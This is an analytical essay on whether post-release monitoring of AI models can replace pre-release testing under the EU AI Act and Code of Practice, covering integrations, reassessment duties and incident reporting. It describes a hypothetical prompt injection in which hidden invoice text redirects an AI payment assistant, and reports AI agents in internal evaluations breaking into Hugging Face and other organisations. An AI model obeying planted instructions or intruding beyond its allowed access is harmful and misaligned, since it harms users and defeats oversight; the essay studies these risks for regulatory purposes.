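# Monitoring AI models after release: can watching real downstream integrations replace testing them in advance?

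## What a model developer can know before and after release

Post-market monitoring of an AI model means gathering information about the model from the time its developer places it on the market until the developer withdraws it. In anticipatory testing, the developer or an outside evaluator tries the model before release, under conditions that resemble the products other companies will foreseeably build on it. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to both. Independent experts wrote the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are highly capable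 models whose possible harms could spread at scale. A model is legally presumed to be this capable once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The developer of such a model supplies a component, and other companies decide what it goes into, many of them after release. Whether the developer could test less before release and monitor more afterwards depends on what it can know at each stage.

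### One model, many systems

The AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are examples. Article 3 defines "AI system" but not "AI model" on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when it screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models. For today's neural networks, the paper proposes defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers fixed by training) together with the architecture (the arrangement of computations that uses those numbers). It defines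 the system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

The same model can run in a chatbot, a coding agent and a hospital tool. The chatbot adds only a chat window, some standing instructions and perhaps a filter that blocks certain replies. A person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. In the coding agent, the model can open files, run commands and install software, and it may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work. (The European Commission reasons that such an agent is also a system in the legal sense, because it typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface.) In the hospital tool, the model receives a patient's records and drafts a discharge letter, which a doctor signs at the end of a shift.

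Suppose the model occasionally invents a plausible detail. In the chatbot, it might name a book that doesn't exist. In the coding agent, it might invent the name of a software package that exists only because an attacker registered that name, and the agent then installs the package. In the hospital, it might invent a dose. The model's parameters are identical in all three. A developer can estimate how often the bare model invents details by testing it. But how often an invention hurts someone depends on the installer, the doctor and the hospital's checks, and even the rate of invention can change with the instructions and documents the model receives.

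When something goes wrong in use, someone has to work out whether the fault lies in the model or in the application built on it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the behaviour. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, the data protection authority objected to the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not change the model, and Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in it.

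### The actors and the routes between them

A model developer trained the model behind the hospital tool and placed it on the market, which makes the developer the model's provider under the AI Act. A company that then trained the model further on medical text would be a downstream modifier. A software firm, the downstream provider, built the model into a letter-drafting tool, which it sells. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. The doctor is the user, and the patient has no direct contact with the model or the tool. One company can hold several of these positions, and the Act's definition of a downstream provider expressly covers a firm that integrates its own model. A private person who asks a chatbot for a recipe is a user but not a deployer, since the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity.

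According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model developers, someone who modifies a model takes on a model provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Because the threshold measures computing power rather than change in behaviour, a modifier can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and stay well below it. The original developer then remains the only model provider in the chain, even though it may know nothing about the change.

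A model reaches users by four main routes, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples of each. The developer can put the model in its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can sell direct access through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive replies. Duolingo Max, a language-learning application, uses GPT-4 this way, while OpenAI runs the model. The developer can also let a cloud company resell access, as Mistral did when Microsoft offered Mistral Large on its Azure servers. Or it can publish the weights (the trained parameters) for download, as Meta did with Llama 2, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Whoever runs the model is the model host. The host is the developer in the ChatGPT and Duolingo cases and Microsoft in the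 Mistral case, and it can be anyone who downloads the weights in the Llama 2 case. The developer can observe less when a cloud company hosts the model, and less still when the host is someone who downloaded it.

All four routes count as placing a model on the market, which the law defines as first making it available in the Union. A model therefore has only one such date, but companies keep building new products with it for as long as it is available. Many of those products do not yet exist when the developer has its last chance to test before release.

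### What a developer can reasonably foresee

The standard in EU law is what is "reasonably foreseeable", so the developer is not expected to predict each of those products, but the meaning of the phrase is not fully settled. Article 3 of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as the use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The law firm White & Case objects in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that this definition leaves open whether the intention that counts is the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's. For systems, the objection seems too strong, because Article 3 also defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends and describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The objection has more force for general-purpose models,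 because the definition of intended purpose covers only systems, and when a developer offers a model for almost anything, few uses fall clearly outside what it intended.

The Code of Practice is more definite. Signatories should take account of the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model, and their tests should match the integrations they plan or are considering, as well as those they know of for similar models. This standard concerns kinds of integration. A developer that releases a model in 2026 should expect someone to build a coding agent or a tool for drafting medical letters with it, but may not foresee that one hospital's tool reads scanned handwriting or that one agent holds the password to a live customer database.

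The particulars of an integration have no practical limit. If a downstream provider chooses from 20 tools, such as e-mail, a calendar or a payment service, and each can be absent, read-only or fully usable, there are 3²⁰ possible configurations, or about 3.5 billion. At one test per second, the developer would need about 110 years to try each one once. Integrations also vary in their free-text standing instructions, customer data and user behavior, which can't be counted this way.

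Testing can still be useful, because most of those 3.5 billion configurations would behave much like their neighbours. A tester can group them and sample from each group, as engineers do with other products that they cannot try in every condition. How well a sample predicts the rest is an open question. The number of configurations also explains only part of what developers miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the immaturity of methods for anticipating misuse partly to the way capabilities depend on context, prompting, tools and downstream interactions. But it also reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios at all, a failing that is easier to fix than the number of configurations.

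### What comes to light after release, and who holds it

At release, information flows mostly from the developer to downstream providers. The developer has to give them documentation on the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and on the kind of data used to develop it. Afterwards, those providers or their customers have the more interesting knowledge, and the developer needs some of it.

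Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop sort this knowledge into three kinds. Stein and Dunlop had drawn up the scheme earlier in 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In *Safe beyond sale* (2024), written for the institute, they complained that AI was spreading rapidly while "information about deployment is missing".

*Model integration and usage* information covers which companies have built the model into applications, in which industries and regions, and how heavily they use it. The model host usually holds this information because the requests pass through its servers. Government surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, can supply a coarser version.

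*Application usage* information covers what happens inside an application, including what people ask for (a CV screening, a medical answer), how much the application relies on tools, and conversation logs. The application's developer usually holds this information. The host receives and processes much of the same data, but the application's developer and users often expect the host not to inspect it, and the host may limit itself to anonymous processing for safety and commercial purposes.

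*Impact and incident* information concerns effects on people and society, from a single injury or near miss to changes in employment. Observers outside the supply chain are often better placed to collect it, through incident databases, surveys of affected people and economic statistics. Stein and colleagues also include misuse statistics in this category, such as how many requests a company declined or how many accounts it closed. Companies hold those figures, however, and a company that has to report them may have a reason to detect less misuse.

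In the hospital case, a different party holds each of the three kinds of data. The host knows that a certain software firm sends a lot of text on weekday afternoons. The software firm may know that doctors at one hospital keep correcting the doses in its drafts. The hospital knows that a patient came to harm. None of them alone can connect the harm to the model, which is why Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three kinds of data, an approach they call "interconnected" monitoring. Integration and usage data are difficult to collect at scale when people run downloaded weights on their own hardware, because the hosts are small and scattered. Their paper argues for linking the data but does not test the idea, and it presents no case in which linked data revealed a fault that separate data had not.

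### Three claims and four questions

Arguments for monitoring tend to slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

The weakest claim is that monitoring supplements testing. A developer that watches a model in use will learn things that its tests did not reveal. Few people would dispute this, and Stein and colleagues support at least this claim when they state that information from before deployment cannot fully predict downstream impacts.

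A stronger claim is that monitoring determines what developers test next. They turn an unexpected event in use into a new test for the released model or its successor. This works only if the people who run the tests learn of the event and act on it. The Code is based on this idea. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before release, and what they learn afterwards can oblige them to deepen or repeat it.

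The strongest claim for monitoring, that it lets a developer skip a test, holds only if monitoring brings the problem to someone who can act while the damage is still small, and the developer can still change or withdraw the model. A run of clumsy discharge letters might meet these conditions. Help with building a weapon would not, because the user has every reason to hide it and one success may be the whole catastrophe. Once the weights are published, no harm meets the last condition, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Tests can never cover every integration, and people often conclude that developers should monitor the real ones instead, but gaps in testing do not show that monitoring would fill them. Testing can also find a fault before anyone outside is exposed to it, which monitoring cannot do because it starts after release.

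Which of the claims a real case supports depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What did the developer test before release, and did any of the tests resemble the integration that went wrong?
2. Who noticed the problem first: the developer, a downstream provider, a user or an outsider?
3. How long did it take, from release to discovery and from discovery to correction?
4. What did the developer reassess afterwards: one feature, the model's whole risk assessment, or nothing?

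If a simple test would have found the fault, the case counts against replacing tests with monitoring, however quickly someone spotted the fault after release. If an outsider noticed it first, observation worked but the developer's own monitoring did not. A correction without any reassessment is consistent with the claim that monitoring supplements testing, but does not support the claim that monitoring guides later tests. These answers need some caution because developers do not publish everything they test, so a missing report does not prove that no test was done. Known incidents also include only faults that somebody noticed, so any collection of them makes monitoring look better at finding problems than it is.

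## The monitoring and reassessment duties in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act places four duties on the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise from the model's use; to track and report serious incidents; and to protect the model against theft and intrusion. The article does not mention post-market monitoring. For these models, the term comes from recital 114, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, which gives it only as an example of how a developer might keep assessing risk after release. The Code's Safety and Security chapter makes post-market monitoring a commitment.

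A developer can comply with Article 55 without signing the Code, but the European Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories mainly gain predictability, because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

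The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains all the duties discussed here. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. Many signatories have no active duties under that chapter because they have no model with systemic risk.

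### What the developer must assess before release

An invented case shows how the chapter's measures fit together. In March, a developer releases a model through its API. In June, a start-up uses it to build an assistant that pays household bills. The model controls a web browser with access to the user's e-mail, utility companies and payment account, and it can pay any invoice of up to €500 without asking. By September, 200,000 people use the assistant. An attacker could hide text on an invoice page that instructs the model to pay a different account, which is known as prompt injection. If this worked once on every user, the loss could reach €100 million.

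Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code, a developer that has signed must carry out a full assessment at least before it places the model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one by testing and other means, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others.

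Recital (b) includes foreseeable integrations in this assessment, along with the system's architecture and the computing resources available when the model runs. These factors can determine whether a safeguard works. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous questions in a chat window may still follow instructions it reads on an invoice page.

The recital sets out a principle, and Appendix 3.2 contains the working rule. It ties the tests to integrations "planned or considered for the model" and to known integrations of similar models. Matching these integrations can mean testing with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its outputs). Similar models, which can include competitors' models, are those that the signatory assumes, from the information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave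 in certain ways) and affordances. Their integrations count only if the signatory cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

If a product built on a rival's model was already paying bills in February and the developer knew about it, the developer should have tested its own model with a browser and a dummy payment account before releasing it in March. If nobody had built such a product yet, the duty depends on the words "planned or considered", and the text does not specify whose plans count. It could mean only the developer's own plans, or it could also cover a customer's plan once the developer hears of it. The wider reading fits recital (b) better, because the recital concerns software into which anyone might integrate the model.

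Suppose the developer tested the model as a chatbot, as a coding agent and in a browser that could read pages but not log in anywhere. In its Model Report, the developer must explain its assumptions about how others will integrate the model, for example that a person will approve every payment. It must also name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

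It is debatable whether the danger in this example belongs in the assessment. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models, because much weaker ones can also pay bills and fall for the same trick. But 200,000 people would be unlikely to trust a much weaker model with their payment accounts, and a weakness in a popular model exposes every assistant built on it. If the developer is right, the chapter does not cover the danger and none of the later duties apply to it. Much of the ordinary harm that integrations cause, such as a wrong dose in one hospital's discharge letter, probably falls outside the chapter for this reason. The rest of the example assumes that the developer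 accepts the risk as systemic.

### What counts as monitoring

Measure 3.5 commits signatories to "appropriate" post-market monitoring. They monitor to find out whether a systemic risk may no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They also use their best efforts to gather evidence for their forecasts of when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached so far. (A tier is a level of risk that the signatory defines mainly by what a model can do.)

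The information has to cover the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. For integrations, affordances matter most. Appendix 1.3.3 lists them with other sources of risk, including the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of end-users, which counts people who use the model through a system built on it. The start-up changed all three without changing the model's parameters. It would therefore be hard to argue that a signatory can monitor affordances while ignoring what its customers build.

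How the signatory should look is much less definite. Measure 3.5 gives eleven example methods, sorted here by where the evidence comes from.

| Where the evidence comes from | Methods in Measure 3.5 | What it might reveal about the bill-paying assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who contact the developer | End-user feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident reporting forms; bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults); frequent dialogue with affected groups | A user reports a strange payment, provided that the user knows whose model it was |
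| Outside tests and research | Community evaluations and public leaderboards; support for scientific study of the model | Researchers show that hidden text can redirect a payment |
| Public sources | Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use | The start-up advertises its product, or fraudsters exchange texts that work |
| The developer's own records | Privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis; information on breaches of use restrictions; monitoring of what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before it answers) | One customer's requests consist almost entirely of payment pages |

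Signatories need only "take into account" these methods. A developer that reads the list and adopts one method has arguably met that requirement. But it must still be able to defend its monitoring as appropriate, which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A feedback form on the developer's website would be a poor way to learn about the start-up, whose users may never visit that site. The AI Office can also ask for the developer's key decisions on risk assessment, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of them.

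None of the eleven methods mentions downstream providers. The start-up could use a reporting channel, but none of the methods is to ask customers what they have built. In recital (e), signatories recognise that cooperating with licensees and downstream providers is important and may involve agreements to share information, but the recital does not commit them to making such agreements.

The Code is stricter about a signatory's own products. If the developer sells or uses systems that contain its model, it must monitor the model in those systems. If the developer had launched the bill-paying assistant itself, it would have had to monitor the model there.

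Measure 3.5 also commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the model. Evaluators receive the most capable version on the market, any chains of thought it produces, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This work counts as monitoring, but the evaluators are testing the model. They don't receive the start-up's records, so they could attack a mock invoice page in a laboratory but could not tell how often the real assistant encounters a poisoned one. Their advantage over pre-release testers is that they can copy products that did not exist before the release.

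### From an observation to a reassessment

In July, an engineer at the developer notices the start-up's traffic. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. A material change in the model's use or its integrations is one of five examples of such grounds. The others are:

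- a condition that the signatory itself named in the Model Report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through access to more tools;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- something suggests that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate, such as evidence that the tests do not represent real use.

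The developer has at least two grounds for reassessment, because the integration has changed and the assumption that a person approves every payment no longer holds. The glossary does not define "material", so an assistant with 50 users in June might not have counted as a material change. By September the assistant had 200,000 users, and the developer could hardly deny that the change was material.

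Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment whenever these grounds exist, so new wording alone is not enough for the update. The developer need not repeat parts that are still appropriate, so it can leave its biological weapons tests alone and concentrate on hijacked payments. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a careful reassessment would probably take a month or more. Once the developer has approved the update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

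The deadline for the reassessment depends on who made the change. If the developer adds a payment tool to its own model and that deliberate change calls for an update, it must finish the assessment before making the change available. If the start-up adds the same tool, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. Some difference is unavoidable, because a developer can hardly assess a product it has never heard of. But the Code therefore allows a period in which users of other companies' integrations depend on an assessment that did not cover what they are using.

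The Code has no explicit rule that the developer must suspend the start-up's access while it reassesses the model. Measure 4.2 applies when the developer finds that a risk is unacceptable or can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. The developer must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the model again. The restriction can be narrow. For example, the developer could change its licence to forbid products from making payments without the user's confirmation, train the model to ignore instructions on web pages, and test it again in the mock payment site. At least at first, the developer decides how much of this is necessary.

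Even when nobody has noticed a reason to reassess a model, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. The update must be based on a full assessment. For the model released in March, the first would be due in September. A signatory is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model for every systemic risk.

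The exception for an unchanged model does not mention use or integrations, although Measure 7.6 lists these separately from affordances as grounds for an update. The developer in the example could argue that its model has not changed since March and that only the start-up's product is new. The best reply is that access to a browser and a payment account is an affordance, whoever provides it. Appendix 1.3.3 supports this reply by listing access to tools, but the separate entry for integrations in Measure 7.6 counts against it. If the developer's argument succeeds, the six-monthly check is not required for an unchanged model, even when customers have greatly changed how it is used and what it is connected to.

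The damage would be limited, because the exception removes only the scheduled update. A developer that has noticed the start-up must still reassess the model. Signatories must also review their Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they manage systemic risk, at least every 12 months. That review has to consider how others use their models now and are likely to use them over the next year. The developer might discover the start-up this way, but the review concerns its procedures in general and could come nine months after the assistant went on sale.

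### Whether monitoring adds to the tests or directs them

One reading of the Code, which the text strongly supports, is that monitoring only adds to testing. A signatory must complete a full assessment before release, and no measure allows it to postpone a test because it plans to monitor the model closely afterwards. Even staged access, which Measure 5.1 lists as a possible safeguard, works alongside the assessment. Measure 3.5 could have let signatories test less if they monitored more, but it does not.

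The Code comes closest to offering such a choice in its rules on similarly safe models, which let a signatory compare a new model with a safe reference model. The new model qualifies for a given risk if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, if the signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, and if nothing else suggests a material increase in it. The signatory then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. The reference model normally needs a completed assessment of its own, but a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without one, provided the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. For these older models, a period of use without alarming evidence can partly replace a full assessment. This only helps new models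 that are no more dangerous than their predecessors, so the models that most need testing don't benefit.

The text also supports another reading, in which what a developer learns about one model's integrations determines the tests for the next. Under Measure 2.1, signatories draw up their list of possible risks using post-market monitoring, serious incidents and near misses, including those of similar models. Appendix 3.2 makes known integrations of similar models part of the expected use that tests must match. Once a developer knows that a start-up gives its current model a payment account to pay bills, it has to test the next model with one before release, unless it can rule out a similar use.

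A single product could affect what several developers have to test. A rival that reads about the start-up in a newspaper gains the same knowledge, and if its own model is similar, it has the same duty.

A developer probably can't disregard its experience with an old model by arguing that a new, far more capable model no longer has materially "similar" capabilities. Customers usually move their products to the new model, so the developer must at least be considering the old integrations for it, and Appendix 3.2 covers considered integrations without requiring any similarity between models.

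The two readings are compatible, since monitoring can add to the tests of a released model and guide the tests of its successor. Neither reading supports replacing a test with monitoring. A developer that wanted to do so could at most cite recital (f), in which signatories recognise that alternative methods deserve consideration if a developer can demonstrate that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The developer would then need evidence that monitoring catches the relevant failures before they do serious harm.

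### The incentive not to look

Several of the duties depend on what the developer knows. Appendix 3.2 covers the integrations of similar models only if they are "known to the Signatory". Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of how others integrate its model into AI systems, but only insofar as it is aware of this. The deadline for updating the Model Report is counted from when the signatory becomes aware of the grounds for an update. A critic could object that this rewards ignorance. A developer that never learns of the bill-paying assistant has no payment tests to run, nothing to add to its description and no reassessment to begin, so it avoids the month or more of work that resulted from the engineer noticing the traffic in July.

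Measure 3.5 itself requires developers to look for information. A developer that deliberately avoids information about its customers is not conducting appropriate monitoring, so it breaches that measure even if it meets all its other commitments. Other parts of the Code support this reading. Under Commitment 9, signatories review media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases to identify serious incidents. They also agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which rules out reading "known" as permission to avoid finding out.

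This answers the objection well for conspicuous products. The bill-paying assistant has a website, advertisements and 200,000 users, and a developer that missed it would have trouble defending its monitoring. The answer is weaker for private integrations. Suppose a large company builds the same assistant for its accounts department, under a contract that the developer will keep no record of the requests. The company doesn't advertise the tool, its employees don't discuss it on forums, and the contract rules out the most informative method on the list. The developer could have refused the contract, but Stein and colleagues pointed out that customers often expect this kind of privacy.

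A developer can therefore choose modest monitoring that misses many integrations, because the Code sets no minimum share of traffic to analyse or number of customers to question. Much depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "appropriate". An easy fix would be to extend Appendix 3.2 to integrations that the signatory could have discovered with reasonable effort, so that signatories would not benefit from being unaware of them. The AI Office could propose this change when it reviews the Code, which it will do at least every two years.

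### What downstream providers have to send upwards

The developer would need to search less if the start-up had to report to it. The parts of the AI Act that govern relations along the supply chain contain no such rule. Article 53 requires the developer to supply documentation to companies downstream. Article 25 covers high-risk systems, which are mainly systems for sensitive purposes and safety components of regulated products. It requires a company that supplies a component of such a system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, so again the supplier informs its customer. The Code cannot fill the gap because it binds only model developers. Measure 9.1 has them tell downstream providers and others where to report serious incidents, but the Code does not let them require anyone to report.

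Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform its provider. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. If a recruitment firm builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, the employer using it would pass evidence to the recruitment firm, which would report serious incidents to the authorities. None of these articles requires the recruitment firm to pass the evidence to the model developer.

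Even this partial flow has not really begun, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* include those used in employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems in products already covered by EU safety law.

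On paper, the Omnibus does not delay Articles 72 and 73. The amended *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the two articles are in Chapter IX, so they have applied since 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* likewise describes the extension as covering the bulk of the high-risk obligations under Chapter III. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of the postponed chapter. Until that section applies, it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce the articles against any system. The legislators seem to have taken the same view, since the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. Equivalent duties for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

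The law never required downstream providers to send this evidence to model developers. The delay postpones the date from which many of them must hold organised evidence that a developer could ask for. Some may escape the duty for much longer. Under Article 111, as the European Parliament and Council have now worded it, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2026 and stays much the same might therefore never need a monitoring plan. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

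The Omnibus does strengthen the flow of information from suppliers to their customers, by adding fines for suppliers that tell them too little. The fines cover breaches of Article 25(4), which requires written agreements between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. They also cover Article 25(2), which requires the original provider of a system to help a company that takes over its role, for example after changing the system substantially. But no rule requires a customer to tell the model developer how it uses the model.

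These rules would probably not affect the bill-paying start-up, because paying household bills does not obviously fall into any of the high-risk categories, so Article 72 may not apply to it even after December 2027. The developer's remaining option is to set requirements in the contract for its API. It could require the start-up to give notice before any product gains the power to spend money, or to provide regular figures on failed and disputed payments. Recital (e) anticipates agreements of this kind, but a developer can comply with every measure in the Code without making one. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it can put the same conditions in the licence, but it may never find out who has downloaded the model.

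## Incident reports to the AI Office and its first questions about monitoring

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a model developer to tell the AI Office once it learns that its model had a part in a serious incident. Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter adds procedures and deadlines. The first prominent test of this duty came in July 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In August the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, some about how they monitor released models.

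### What Commitment 9 requires

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. To find such incidents, signatories consider police reports, the press and the methods in Measure 3.5. They also tell downstream providers, users and others how to report incidents to the developer or directly to the authorities.

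Suppose that in October an attacker plants hidden instructions on a utility company's invoice pages, and several thousand users of the bill-paying assistant lose money. They would complain to the start-up, whose name is on the product, or to their banks, and the start-up might mistake the losses for ordinary fraud. A reporting channel helps only when someone suspects the model, much as doctors report a drug's side effects only if they suspect the drug.

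The deadlines run from the moment the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the weeks in which the start-up blamed ordinary fraud would not count. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. Except in exceptional circumstances, the first report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
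- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The lost payments would fall into the last group if the harm is serious. The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Later reports analyze the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. They also include patterns from post-market monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Act legal's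 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

In the invoice case, the start-up would hold most of the evidence of the root cause, such as the pages the model read and the payments it then made. The developer could ask for these records, but the Code gives it no right to them. The developer only has to report to the best of its knowledge and state what is missing, so it could meet every deadline without being able to explain why the model followed the instructions in the invoice.

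Commitment 9 covers a model's entire life, whereas post-market monitoring starts only at release. An incident in the developer's own laboratory can therefore fall under the commitment before any customer uses the model.

### Who reported the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It publicly disclosed it on 16 July 2026 and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026), had already reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know which model the agent used. OpenAI publicly identified the models on 21 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and they were taking part in an internal evaluation.

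Senior officials told Reuters that OpenAI had informed the Commission about its incident before it told the public (Financial Express, *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, 2026). They said the same of Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. The officials did not say when either company notified the Commission, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline. That would also depend on when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

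In this case the victim detected the event, the developer identified the model, and the AI Office learned of the connection from the developer. The report arrived, but OpenAI was running the models itself, so it had the records and needed nothing from a customer. The incident is weak evidence that reporting would work for a fault in another company's product, where the developer may not know about the fault and the downstream provider may not know that the model caused it.

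### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI was obliged to tell the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. A plausible reason for the distinction is that OpenAI tested a released model alongside an unreleased one. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties as its provider. On this reading, the AI Office's right to be told depends on which models the developer tested. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, it might not have had to report an equally serious intrusion.

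In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, doubts that even the July incident was reportable. He cites Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model is on the market, and Article 55(1)(c), which places the reporting duty on developers of models that are on the market. OpenAI had not released the affected model and was running an internal evaluation, so he sees no clear reporting channel. He calls the gap structural, because developers carry out their most demanding tests before release, and contrasts it with aviation, where independent investigators also cover test flights.

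A weakness in his argument is that it treats the incident as the work of an unreleased model alone. Article 2(8) exempts what a developer does before it releases a model, and it is hard to see how that exemption could cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

For models that stay in the laboratory, the best reply comes from Andrš (2026), who argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it publicly. Recital 97 gives this view some support. It states that the obligations should not apply to a developer's own model used in purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Internal use is therefore not automatically exempt, though a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in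 real-world conditions. This supports Andrš's view less than it seems to, because the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape from a closed test.

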